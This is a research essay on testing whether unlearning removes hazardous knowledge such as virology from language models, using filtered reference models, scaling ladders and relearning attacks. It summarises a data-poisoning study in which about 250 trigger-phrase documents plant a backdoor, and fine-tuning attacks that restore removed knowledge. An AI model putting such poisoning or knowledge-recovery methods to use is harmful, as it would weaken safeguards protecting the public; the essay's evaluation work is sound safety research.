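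The comparison with poisoning is limited, because an attacker designs poisoned documents to teach one simple behaviour, while a subject like virology consists of thousands of facts, and a model can't learn a fact from documents that don't contain or imply it. Rathi and Radford's slowdown also kept growing up to 1.8 billion parameters, although their larger models must have read more text that the filter missed. But slowdown compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, and both could be learning more medicine as they grow. Someone worried about misuse cares how much the filtered model knows, and that can rise even as the slowdown grows.

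Rathi and Radford warn that the curve could be U-shaped. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses, or from a handful of examples that a search tool supplies during use. It might also work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary science left in its training data, which a small model could not do. They call for scaling studies beyond 7 billion parameters.

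## Whether a small reference can test a claim about a large model

A developer with a 64-billion-parameter model can train a 1-billion-parameter reference using about one four-thousandth of the compute a full-size one needs. Whether the small reference is useful depends on what the developer compares it with.

Let U(n) be the score of an unlearned model with n parameters on a test of the forbidden subject, and R(n) the score of a reference of the same size. The gap at size n is

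G(n) = U(n) − R(n)

The developer can measure G at small sizes, but it claims that G(N) is close to zero for the large size N. The notation also covers relearning tests if the score is the number of tokens a model needs to reach a given loss.

### Two ways to use a small reference

The obvious shortcut is to test the large unlearned model against the small reference, which measures

U(N) − R(n) = G(N) + [R(N) − R(n)]

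The term in brackets is how much a model trained without hazardous knowledge improves just from being larger. Nobody can calculate it without the large reference, so a difference between the two models could come from leftover knowledge, size, or both.

The other practice is to extrapolate from matched pairs. At each of several small sizes n, the developer trains a filtered and an unfiltered model, applies its unlearning method to the unfiltered one, and measures G(n). It then extrapolates the trend in G to N. Developers already predict how well a larger model will do by using a scaling ladder, a series of models of increasing size trained by one recipe.

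In this invented example, two developers have each unlearned virology from a 64-billion-parameter model, and the scores are percentages on a virology test:

| Parameters | Reference | Method A | Gap for A | Method B | Gap for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 | 22 | +2 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 billion | 25 | 27 | +2 | 20 | −5 |
| 16 billion | 30 | 32 | +2 | 20 | −10 |
| 64 billion | 35 (never trained) | 37 | +2 | 20 | −15 |

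Compared with the 1-billion-parameter reference, method A's large model scores 17 points too high and method B's matches it exactly. Projecting the gaps from the ladder's three small sizes reverses that ranking, giving +2 for A and −15 for B, which are the true values. Method B's model is probably suppressing answers, since it scores far below a model never trained on the hazardous knowledge.

The three small references would take 6.7% of the compute needed for the 64-billion-parameter one, if the training text grows in proportion to model size. Nearly all of that goes to the 16-billion-parameter model. Training the unfiltered partners would double the total compute, unless the developer already has them.

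The projection works here because the invented gaps change by the same amount at every step. Real gaps may not.

### Evidence that training data has similar effects at different sizes

Any extrapolation of this kind assumes that a change in the training data moves small and large models in the same direction. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this by training models with 57 million and 760 million parameters on each of ten training sets. Six came from a single source or collection, such as Wikipedia or arXiv articles. Algorithms had selected the other four, including one made up of the examples expected to hurt performance most. The small models used 175 times less compute than the large ones. (An appendix describes the small model in the same comparison as having 80 million parameters and using 85 times less.)

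The team then plotted the small models' losses against the large models' losses on six test sets. The correlation was high on four of them: two collections of general text, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. It was weaker on SQuAD, which asks questions about a supplied passage, and on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Khaddaj and his co-authors chart the correlations but don't list the coefficients. The correlation was again weakest on SQuAD and TriviaQA with a still smaller model of about 40 million parameters, which used 370 times less compute.

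TriviaQA is the closest of the six to a test of hazardous knowledge, so its weaker correlation matters more here than the strong correlations on web text. But it is only one test set, and a model this small can answer few trivia questions whatever its training data.

Where the losses do fall close to a straight line, the large model's loss is

L(N) = a + b × L(n)

Applying this to a filtered and an unfiltered training set and subtracting gives

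effect of filtering at N = b × effect of filtering at n

The constant a cancels. If b is positive, a filter that raises the loss of a small model will also raise the loss of a large one, so small models alone can show the direction of the effect. They can't show its size, which depends on b, because estimating b takes at least two large models trained on different data.

The experiment has two limitations. A training set of Wikipedia articles differs from one of Markdown files far more than a web corpus differs from the same corpus without virology, so small models could rank such different sets correctly and still be wrong about subtler changes. The team also trained every model from scratch, so the results apply to references and unfiltered models but not to U(n), the score of a model that has been through unlearning.

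When Khaddaj and colleagues used small models to choose training text for the 760-million-parameter model, the benefit held only until the small model's compute fell to about a quarter of the large one's. So a correlation that holds across a 175-fold difference in compute may not be a reliable basis for decisions across the same difference.

#### How often small models pick the right data

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, each on one of 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They compared the collections in pairs and counted how often the one that gave the better small model also gave the better 1-billion-parameter model on ten multiple-choice tests.

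Models with 150 million parameters picked the better collection in about 80% of pairs, using roughly 2% of the compute of the large runs. With 300 pairs, they would be wrong about 60 times, compared with 150 for a coin toss. Some of the collections were versions of one corpus with a source left out, such as computer code or Reddit posts. Leaving out a source is much like building a reference, but the tests measured general ability, not knowledge of the missing source.

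How often the predictions were right depended on the test. Small models could predict results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with 100,000 times less compute than it took to train the large models. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the predictions were barely better than chance until the team used partly trained copies of the large models.

One result counts against the ladder. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting a curve through several small sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the models at one size. In principle a curve should do better, because a ranking at one size can't reveal a crossover, where one collection starts behind and overtakes the other as the models grow. The trends did cross often, but random variation between runs made real crossovers hard to identify. For some collections, the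 scores of 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seeds had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. A gap of 2 points between an unlearned model and its reference, like the one for method A, could easily be due to the seed alone.

### Small models that know too little

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of four-option questions and guesses the rest at random. Its accuracy is then

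k + (1 − k) / 4

A small unfiltered model that knows 4% of the answers scores 28%, and a reference that knows none scores 25%. *Deep Ignorance* removed questions with giveaway options and kept 868. On those questions, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2 points, so a gap of 3 points is inconclusive. Any unlearning method would appear to match the reference because the small model had hardly any knowledge to remove.

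This floor effect is worse for a ladder than for a single comparison. If every small pair shows a gap of zero, the projected gap is also zero at any size, even for a method that fails badly at 64 billion parameters.

The probability a small model gives to the right answer is sometimes a more useful measure than its accuracy. Accuracy changes only when the right answer becomes more probable than the wrong ones, but its probability can rise long before that. Magnusson and colleagues found that using this probability instead of accuracy in the small models raised the share of correct decisions on two programming tests from near chance to about 80%, but made almost no difference on two mathematics tests. Khaddaj and colleagues found that small models scored no better than guessing on two other tests, HellaSwag and COPA, though their losses still correlated highly with those of the large models.

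In *DataDecide*, plain accuracy tended to become a better predictor than the finer measure once the small models' compute was within a factor of ten of the target's, so a ladder should record both.

No measure can detect knowledge that the small unfiltered model never acquired. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes abrupt changes in how much a model learns as its size, or the share of knowledge-rich text in its training data, passes a critical point. It also describes a power law relating model size to how often a fact must appear in the data for the model to learn it. If every model in a ladder is below such a point for virology, filtering will have almost no effect on any of them, and the target might be the first model that would learn virology from unfiltered data.

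### Large models that know too much

If large references can infer missing facts from permitted ones, their scores could rise faster than small models suggest. Suppose that answering a question takes three permitted facts, and a model succeeds only if it knows all three. If a small reference has an independent probability of 0.5 of knowing each fact, it answers 12.5% of such questions. A large one with a probability of 0.9 answers 73%. The probability of knowing each permitted fact has less than doubled, but the score on the forbidden subject has grown nearly sixfold, so a straight line extrapolated from small models' results would greatly underestimate it.

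A direct comparison with a small reference would count all of that as leftover knowledge. This error should affect the gap between matched models less, because an unlearned model of the same size can make the same inferences, provided unlearning has not damaged its knowledge of the permitted facts. How much filtered models infer is unknown. The studies that filtered a subject from the training data of models of several sizes measured the effect on loss, which doesn't separate facts a model worked out from facts it read.

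The reference's score hardly changes with model size when the forgotten facts can't be inferred from anything else. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) tests Llama models fine-tuned on TOFU's invented authors, using a memorisation score where higher means less sign of the forgotten facts. The references, fine-tuned without two of the authors, score 0.543, 0.541 and 0.533 at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, while the models fine-tuned on all the authors score 0.064, 0.012 and 0.002. Even the direct comparison would work here, since the smallest reference scores almost the same as the largest. This may not hold for hazardous subjects, because much of virology follows from other biology, whereas an invented author's birthplace doesn't follow from anything else in the training data.

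#### How few documents a large model needs

Shilov and colleagues' argument that larger models need more accurate filters draws on experiments with data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models in total, including some on half or double the usual amount of text, with three random seeds for each setting.

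They then gave each model ordinary text with and without the trigger and measured how garbled the continuations were. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 the attack failed. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so more than 20 times as much clean text did not weaken their effect.

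If a filter that misses a fixed share of poisoned documents let through 100 of them for a 600-million-parameter model, it would let through about 2,200 for a 13-billion-parameter model, whose training set is 22 times larger. The small model would be safe, and its behaviour would not reveal that the large one was unsafe.

The analogy supports only the point about dilution, so a developer should count the documents that get past the filter as well as measure their share. It doesn't give a safe number of leaked virology papers, because those teach many facts rather than one behaviour. Souly and colleagues say they tested a narrow set of backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger) and leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. The closest match in a filtered corpus is probably a single short procedure copied across many websites.

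The smallest model's threshold for this attack also applied to the largest model when measured as a number of documents, but not as a share of the training data.

### How unlearning itself changes with size

Researchers have studied the unlearned model in each pair less. Qiu and colleagues note that most unlearning experiments use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. This is partly because of the benchmarks. MUSE, for example, supplies its target and retrained models only at 7 billion parameters, so a team that wants a range of sizes has to train the others itself.

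Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, write that they know of no earlier systematic study of how model size affects unlearning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on TOFU and measured how much the models' answers overlapped with the trained ones. Before unlearning, the overlap grew as N^0.269 for questions in their original wording and as N^0.111 for paraphrased questions, where N is the number of parameters. A model with ten times the parameters would score 1.9 times as high on the original questions and 1.3 times as high on the paraphrases.

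The team then applied two unlearning methods. Its own method lowers the probability of a token to be forgotten only while that token is still more probable than the likely alternatives. SimNPO treats the answers to be forgotten as examples to avoid. The larger models had memorised more, but with both methods the forget scores ended up in a similar range at every size, so the larger models seemed to unlearn just as well. They also kept more of their other abilities.

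These scores depend on what the models answer, so the larger ones could have more knowledge that their answers don't show. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, found signs of this in much smaller models. They trained four models with 20 million to 210 million parameters from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies and on questions about half of the people. They then made the models unlearn the answers to questions about some of the other people, but left the biographies out of the unlearning.

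To see what remained, they gave each model the opening of a biography sentence to complete, such as a name followed by "was born on". As the models grew, unlearning suppressed the answers to questions more effectively but left more of the sentence completions intact. A developer could therefore conclude that unlearning improves or worsens with scale, depending on which test they used.

The trend with frequency was more consistent. Half of the unlearning targets came from biographies that appeared ten times as often in the training data as the others, and these were harder to unlearn at every model size. Krishnan and colleagues then tested real facts, such as capital cities and book authors, in a 7-billion-parameter model whose training data is public. This model was more than 30 times the size of their largest small one, and the more frequent facts were again harder to remove.

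#### Relearning speed

There is even less evidence on how relearning speed changes with model size. The main evidence is Rathi and Radford's comparison of RMU with filtering, whose largest model has 1.8 billion parameters.

Relearning is hard to compare across model sizes because it depends heavily on the attack's settings. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) reports that cutting the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) to a tenth of its usual value left WMDP biology scores almost unchanged throughout the attack. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), which includes a reference trained only on the retain set, no model recovered anything with one optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), and every model lost its general abilities with another.

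A learning rate that suits a 1-billion-parameter model could be too low or too high for one with 64 billion. A fair comparison therefore has to use the strongest attack found separately for the unlearned model and its reference at each size, much as Rathi and Radford chose the learning rate for each model.

The choice of attack data matters too. *Distance Is Not Enough* recovered far more with the forgotten examples than with indirect substitutes. A comparison across model sizes that used a mild substitute at one size and the real forget set at another would confuse the effect of the attack data with the effect of model size.

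### Which claims carry over

Rankings of methods have the best support. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tests SimNPO with and without an added term that changes the model's internal representation of the forget set. On a combined unlearning score, the version with the added term won at all three sizes:

| Model | SimNPO | With the added term | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
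| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.681 | 0.731 | 0.050 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.688 | 0.785 | 0.097 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.752 | 0.797 | 0.045 |

A developer who chose between the two methods at 1 billion parameters would have chosen correctly for 8 billion. The size of the gain was harder to predict. A straight line through the first two gains, plotted against the logarithm of model size, predicts a gain of about 0.14 at 8 billion parameters, three times the actual gain. The paper's explanation is that the gain depends on how badly SimNPO was calibrated at each size, and at 3 billion parameters it had removed far too little. Tuning errors like this don't follow a trend, and they could also change the ranking of two methods that perform similarly.

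The direction of a trend also seems to hold from small models to large ones if the measure stays the same. Frequent facts were harder to unlearn at both 20 million and 7 billion parameters, and filtering widened the gap in loss at every size tested. But answers and completions gave conflicting results in the biography experiment, so a trend found with one kind of test may not have the same direction in another.

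Absolute scores can't be reliably extrapolated from small models to large ones. In Di Gennaro and colleagues' experiment, scores can't exceed 1, and for questions in their original wording they were already close to 1 at 7 billion parameters. Extending the fitted power law to 70 billion parameters would give a score of nearly 1.9. Lower limits cause the same problem. A curve fitted in the middle of a bounded scale will eventually predict scores outside it, and a curve fitted where scores are flat near either limit will show no trend.

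These problems also affect pass marks, because a claim that G(N) is within a tolerance τ is a claim about a level. Suppose τ is 3 points and the ladder projects a gap of 2 points, give or take 4. The developer can't say whether its model passes, although it may be quite sure that its method beats a rival with a projected gap of 20. Extrapolation is therefore more useful for rejecting a method than for certifying a model. If the gap is large on every rung and grows with model size, the developer would need a good reason to expect it to vanish at N.

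### A test with one rung held out

Researchers could check all this by predicting the largest model's result from the smaller models alone, then measuring it. The *Deep Ignorance* models are a good place to start because a filtered and an unfiltered model with 6.9 billion parameters are already publicly available. A team would only have to train the smaller pairs.

With sizes of 0.43, 0.86, 1.7 and 3.4 billion parameters, each rung is twice the size of the one below. If the ratio of text to parameters stays fixed, halving the size cuts the compute to a quarter, so the four small models of each kind take

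1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + 1/256 = 0.33

of a full run. Both kinds together take 0.66 of a run, or about $28,000 at the October 2026 index price. Three seeds for every small model would bring that to about $85,000, and would show how much the gaps vary by chance.

The team would then apply, say, six unlearning methods to the unfiltered model at every size, choosing the settings by a rule fixed in advance. It would measure the gap to the reference by accuracy, by the probability of the right answer, and by the number of tokens needed to relearn the subject under the strongest attack found at that size. Accuracy might be useless for the smallest models, because the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model reached only 50% on the public biology questions and smaller ones would presumably be closer to chance.

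Before testing any unlearned model at 6.9 billion parameters, the team would publish predictions of the order of the six methods, the sign of each gap, and the size of each gap with a margin of error. Six methods make 15 pairs, and a random ordering would get about half of them right. For the size of the gap, the projection should be more accurate than simply assuming that the gap at 6.9 billion parameters is the same as at 3.4 billion. If it isn't, the trend has added nothing to the prediction, and *DataDecide* suggests that this could well happen.

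Predicting from 3.4 to 6.9 billion parameters is only a fourfold step in compute. The team should repeat the prediction without the 3.4-billion model, and then without the 1.7-billion model as well, which increases the step to 16-fold and then 64-fold. These predictions require no more training, and they would show how fast the error grows with distance. The step from the *Deep Ignorance* models to Grok 4 is about 22,000-fold, so even a forecast that is accurate at 64-fold would leave most of that distance untested.

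## Filtered models released for others to use

The *Deep Ignorance* team published its models, so researchers can download a never-trained reference with 6.9 billion parameters instead of spending about $43,000 to train one. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page that documents the release on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists 18 models. One is a baseline trained on unfiltered data, and the other 17 had filtered data or some other intervention. (One of the 17 is really just the baseline before annealing.)

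Each pretraining run comes with 101 checkpoints and each annealing run with 11, about one for every 5 billion tokens. Researchers can therefore compare filtered and unfiltered models at the same point in training and see when their knowledge began to differ.

Both training mixes are public, but O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents that their filters removed, as a precaution. An outsider testing an unlearning method therefore doesn't have the forget set. The obvious substitute is WMDP's collection of 24,453 biology papers, which researchers can apply to download. But the strong filter removed about 34.5 million pretraining documents, more than a thousand times as many. If the target model then keeps more knowledge than the filtered reference model, the small sample may be part of the reason.

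### Which models form matched pairs

According to EleutherAI, all the models were trained identically except for the data that the filters removed. The finished unfiltered model therefore forms a matched pair with each of five finished filtered models. The checkpoints from before annealing give three more pairs.

Other pairings differ in more than filtering. A filtered model from before annealing was trained on 50 billion fewer tokens than the finished baseline. The two models trained on corrupted biology texts learned false material about the subject, so they can't stand in for a model that was never trained on it. For the weak annealing filter, the team also replaced the removed documents with others that contained flagged terms but that the classifier had approved, to keep the share of scientific text about the same.

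The name "Weak Filter" can mislead, because that model had the strong filter in pretraining and the weak one only in annealing. The table therefore lists the filter for each stage. "Options shown" and "options hidden" are the team's two versions of the WMDP biology questions, and chance accuracy is about 25% on both.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Options shown | Options hidden | General tests |
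|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Extra weak | Extra weak | 38.02% | 29.37% | 55.83% |
| Weak | Strong | 36.75% | 25.19% | 56.22% |
| Weak | Weak | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |
| Strong | Weak | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Strong | Strong | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |

The last column averages four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. Scores on one of them, which asks for the last word of a passage, vary by up to 7 points between models for no obvious reason. Without that test, all six models average between 58.3% and 59.2% (arithmetic), so filtering barely affected these abilities.

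The hidden-options version is the better test for a reference. Models trained with the four stricter filters score about at chance on it, but 9 to 12 points above chance when the options are shown. Annealing raised the unfiltered model's score by 4.7 points with the options shown and by only 0.3 with them hidden. It probably taught the model more about answering multiple-choice questions than about biology, since the annealing data included many tasks written as instructions.

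These scores can't establish which of the four stricter filters is best. With the options shown, the four models score within 2.8 points of each other, little more than one standard error.

The release also includes models that have undergone unlearning. The team applied circuit breaking to the finished unfiltered model, both alone and with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity to bring out unwanted behaviour and then trains against it. The model given both treatments scored 27.42% with the options shown, 8 points below the strongly filtered reference. With the options hidden it scored 24.44%, the same as the reference. But it soon regained the knowledge in the WikiText test.

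The filtered models were much more resistant to fine-tuning. After 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers on the subject, their scores had risen but were still well below the unfiltered baseline's.

### Later studies that use the models

EleutherAI has used the filtered model to examine why unlearned models recover the removed knowledge so easily. Most unlearning methods, like RMU, also train the model to retain everything else, and perhaps this retain goal protects some of the knowledge meant to be removed. EleutherAI's public code collection, *unlearn*, describes an experiment to test this. Researchers tuned a method until it worked well, then ran it again without the retain goal. They fine-tuned the result on the forgotten subject and compared it with the filtered model. The unlearned models still didn't resist fine-tuning. EleutherAI gives no figures, so the size of the gap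 between them and the filtered model is unclear.

Another method in the collection trains the finished model to imitate the internal activity of a saved checkpoint, the latest one that still scores near chance on the forget subject. That checkpoint isn't a true reference, but it may have learned little enough virology to serve as a teacher.

#### A challenge to relearning tests

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, used the released models to argue that slow relearning does not show that knowledge is missing. They fine-tuned the unfiltered and strongly filtered models on WMDP biology questions for 293 updates, with three random seeds. They also fine-tuned versions whose weights they had changed without changing the function the network computes. A network may learn faster from some equivalent sets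 of weights than from others.

| Model | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

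Rosati and colleagues conclude that the filtered models' resistance is an artefact of how their weights are written. This conclusion seems too strong. A model can do well on training questions by memorising them. On held-out questions, the faster filtered model was still 6 points behind the unfiltered one, though this gap is uncertain because there were only three seeds. The comparison also used a faster-learning form of the filtered model but the unfiltered model as released. Comparing the fastest form of each would be fairer. And the attack lasted only 293 updates, compared with the original 10,000 steps.

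The last row is a bigger problem for relearning tests. That model had trained on all the hazardous text and lost none of the knowledge, yet it learned more slowly than the model that had never trained on the text. An unlearning method could accidentally have the same effect. So a target that relearns as slowly as its reference may still have the knowledge, but in weights that are slow to train. A tester has to try other forms of the weights before concluding that the knowledge is gone.

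Rosati and colleagues also give a mathematical example of information that a relearning test would miss. A model has a single weight θ, which starts at 0 and is also its output. One training example teaches it a secret value Y, which is either +1 or −1. Every later example pulls the weight back towards 0. With learning rate η and m later examples, the weight ends at

θ = η × (1 − η)^m × Y

If η is 0.1 and m is 50, θ is about 0.0005 × Y. The output is almost zero, and teaching the model Y again takes practically as long as teaching a model that never had it. But anyone who can see the weight can read Y from its sign. The paper also gives the opposite case, a model that contains no information about the answers but still learns them in one step.

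Finding a fact in billions of weights is far harder than reading the sign of a single weight, so relearning may still be the best practical test. But these examples show that it can't prove whether a fact is present or absent.

A model can also relearn more slowly than one that only lacks the data. *DETER* (2026) adds active suppression of a subject during pretraining to ordinary document filtering. At every model size tested, models trained this way needed more than twice as many tokens from medical papers to match the unfiltered baseline's loss as models trained with filtering alone. Slow relearning is useful in a safeguard, but it makes the model a poor reference, because a target that had really lost its medical knowledge would relearn faster and appear to have failed.

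### Missing knowledge and changed behaviour

A filtered model can still use the facts it lacks if someone supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions written from the abstracts of biology papers. In the open-book version, the model also gets the abstract that contains the answer. The filtered models and the unfiltered baseline did well on this version, but the filtered models that had also been through circuit breaking did badly.

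This gives researchers a simple additional check on unlearning. A model that has only lost its knowledge should pass the open-book test, as the reference model does. If an unlearned model fails, the method has damaged its ability to read about the subject or trained it not to answer. A developer may well want either result for safety, but shouldn't describe it as forgetting.

In autumn 2026, O'Brien wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, because attackers can fine-tune the model or give it the missing material. He worried that his own paper had been too optimistic. His criticism of filtering as a safeguard matters less for a reference model, which only has to start without the hazardous knowledge.

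Filtering seems to work differently when the aim is to change how a model tends to behave. Maini and colleagues trained smaller models, called SafeLM, on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to trick with prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested variants of one SafeLM model and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered baselines.

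O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how much precise information a behaviour requires. A model trained without insults can still write one using ordinary words and an understanding of people, but it can't report an experimental result that it never read about and can't work out. If this is right, SafeLM is useful for studying how training data shapes a model's tendencies, but not as a reference for claims that knowledge has been removed. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because the two projects also differed in model size, data and training.

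The same limit would apply to a project O'Brien has described, in which researchers would train models without text about AI safety and see how their behaviour changes. These models could be a reference for specific knowledge, such as how developers test their models. A change in how honestly or cooperatively they behaved would be a different kind of result and would need different tests.

### Other models that could serve as references

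Filtered models also exist for protein sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compares models with 3 billion parameters. One was trained on all the data, another was trained without a withheld set of sequences, and a "recovered" model was made by training the filtered one further on the withheld set.

Each model's score was the rank correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements of viral proteins, where 1 means perfect agreement on the order. The filtered model scored 0.116 below the unfiltered one. After 3,000 steps of fine-tuning it was still 0.063 below, though this gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The recovered model ended within 0.001 of the unfiltered one.

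This result bears on the open question about TOFU, which is whether knowledge learned late in training behaves like knowledge learned early. The model that got the material late made much the same predictions as the one that had it throughout. But the experiment didn't test how easily each model could unlearn the material, and results for proteins may not hold for text.

An older model can serve as a reference for anything that first appeared after its training data ended. For example, O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to screen out guessable questions partly because its reported data cut-off was December 2023 and WMDP was published in March 2024, so it was unlikely to have memorised the answers. This works for a benchmark or a news event, but not for virology, which is much older than any language model. An older model also differs from a newer target in size, training recipe and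 the rest of its training data.

Filtered commercial models are harder to study. According to a comment under O'Brien's post, the Chinese developer Moonshot says it filtered training data to limit the hacking ability of a new Kimi model. As with gpt-oss, outsiders would need an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data to measure the filter's effect.

### What a study costs with shared models

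Reusing a matched pair makes a study of unlearning about 30 times cheaper. One fine-tuning attack on a *Deep Ignorance* model took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or 34 GPU-hours. That is almost four times what one would expect from the speed of the pretraining runs.

A team might compare six unlearned models with the filtered reference and the unfiltered baseline, using four attacks on each:

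8 models × 4 attacks × 34 = 1,088 GPU-hours

At the October 2026 index price for the slightly older H100, this costs about $3,000. Training a new matched pair first would add 31,264 GPU-hours, or about $86,000. (H200s usually cost more, and neither figure includes the unlearning itself, which is short.)

The saving shrinks if the team searches thoroughly for the strongest attack. Trying ten settings for every attack would raise the team's cost to about $30,000. The whole study would then cost about four times as much with a new pair as with the shared one.

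The $476,000 computing contract was a good investment for the field if enough teams use the models. Its cost per study falls below the $86,000 for a new pair once there are six studies, at about $79,000 each. This assumes that each team would otherwise have trained its own pair, but most would probably have gone without. EleutherAI's page shows 225 downloads of the unfiltered model in a month, but not how many led to studies.

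Users of the release also avoid paying for expert labels and test questions. WMDP reports that its questions cost more than $200,000 for all three subjects.

### Limits of a shared reference

All these models share the same architecture, hazardous subject and collection of English text. Without instruction tuning, they don't follow users' requests and often repeat themselves, so they can't be used as they are to study refusals or conversation.

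The models are also weaker than the best of their size, so the tests can miss small failures. With the options hidden, the unfiltered model scores only 11.9 points higher than the strongly filtered one. If accuracy fell in proportion to the knowledge removed, a method that left half of that knowledge in place would score about 6 points above the filtered model. This difference is roughly three standard errors, so the test would probably detect it. A method that left a quarter would score only about 3 points above the filtered model, which could easily be due to chance.

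The same accidents of training affect every study that uses the same reference. If the strongly filtered model learned unusually slowly because of its random seed, ten papers that compared their methods with it would all be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. Researchers could also choose methods that suit this particular pair of models, especially if they tune settings on the same questions they use for the final test.

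Researchers can use the release to check whether an unlearning method works on its unfiltered model, but not whether another company has removed virology from a different model, even one with the same 6.9 billion parameters. Suppose the company's model knows much more general biology and scores 45% after unlearning with the options shown. That is about 10 points above the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model, but a version of the company's model that had never trained on the hazardous text might also score 45%. Only a reference model trained with the company's own recipe, on its own data without the hazardous text, would show whether the unlearning had worked.

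## Building a reference during a developer's own training run

A developer already has the data, the training recipe and the computing cluster that outsiders lack, so it can produce a closely matched reference while it trains the target. This adds from about 1% to 100% to the run's compute, depending on how close the match has to be.

### A full filtered twin

The most direct way to build a reference is to train the model twice, once on all the data and once without the hazardous text, as O'Brien and colleagues did with a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

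Beam, a recent open-weight model, gives an idea of how much compute a larger twin would take. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a mixture of experts with 501 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them used for each token, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. By the 6PD formula, its training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 150 times the compute of a *Deep Ignorance* model. Pretraining ran for just under four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 processors, or up to 4.1 million GPU-hours.

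A reference that matched the finished model would take far more compute than that. Beam's reinforcement learning ran for four weeks on about 10,500 of the same processors, or 7.1 million GPU-hours. Repeating the later training would have taken much less compute than repeating the pretraining for Olmo 3, but it would take more for Beam.

The developer can avoid most of this by comparing base models. It would unlearn the subject from the base model before reinforcement learning, then test the result against a filtered base model. This would take a little over a third of the GPU-hours of a complete twin, but it can't detect hazardous knowledge that the model picks up later in training.

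A developer that has a full-size filtered model has little reason to release an unlearned one, because it could release the filtered one. The filtered model is then most useful for calibration. By comparing the unlearned model with it, the developer can measure how well its unlearning method removed virology at full size. This gives some indirect evidence about how well the method would remove another subject from the same model, though that subject may be more or less entangled with the knowledge the model should keep.

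### Filtered copies of the scaling ladder

Developers train many small models before the final run to decide on the recipe, and they could train a filtered copy of each size. If the ladder has rungs at 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the final run's compute, the filtered copies add

0.1% + 1% + 10% = 11.1%

Leaving out the top rung reduces this to 1.1%. The unfiltered partners cost nothing extra because the developer trains them anyway.

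Reflection AI describes a ladder of this kind, with models from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters below the 23-billion target. Every proposed change to the recipe or the data must be tested on it. The team measures each change by its compute efficiency, the inverse of the compute slowdown, so a filter with a 30-fold slowdown on medical text has a compute efficiency of 0.033 on that text. The team treats changes of less than 5% as noise from random seeds and sampling, so a good filter should stay between 0.95 and 1.05 on ordinary text. A developer with such a ladder could test the removal of virology text like any other data change, and would need to add only a validation set on virology.

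If Beam's ladder keeps the final run's ratio of text to active parameters, training a filtered copy of the 6-billion-parameter rung would take 6.6% of the final run's pretraining compute. Filtered copies of four rungs, halving in size from 6 billion to 750 million parameters, would take 8.7% (my calculation). Smaller rungs would add little, because the team found little signal in models with fewer than 500 million active parameters.

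The developer should train the filtered copies only once, after settling on the recipe. A ladder goes through many versions during development, and training a filtered copy of every version would multiply the compute needed without improving the final comparison.

#### Repeated text

Small models can misrepresent the effects of filtering if they never have to repeat text. Beam's final run trained on 5.7 trillion tokens of science and technical text but had only 2.7 trillion different ones, so it went through that text about 2.1 times. A rung with a tenth of the parameters needs only 0.57 trillion tokens and could train without repeating any. To prevent this, Reflection AI shrinks the pool of text for each rung in proportion, so that every model repeats each source about as often as the final one does.

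If a filter removed 10% of the science text and the developer filled the gap by repeating the rest, the final model would go through the remaining science text about 2.35 times (our calculation). Any harm from the extra repetition would show up in the small models only if their text were equally scarce.

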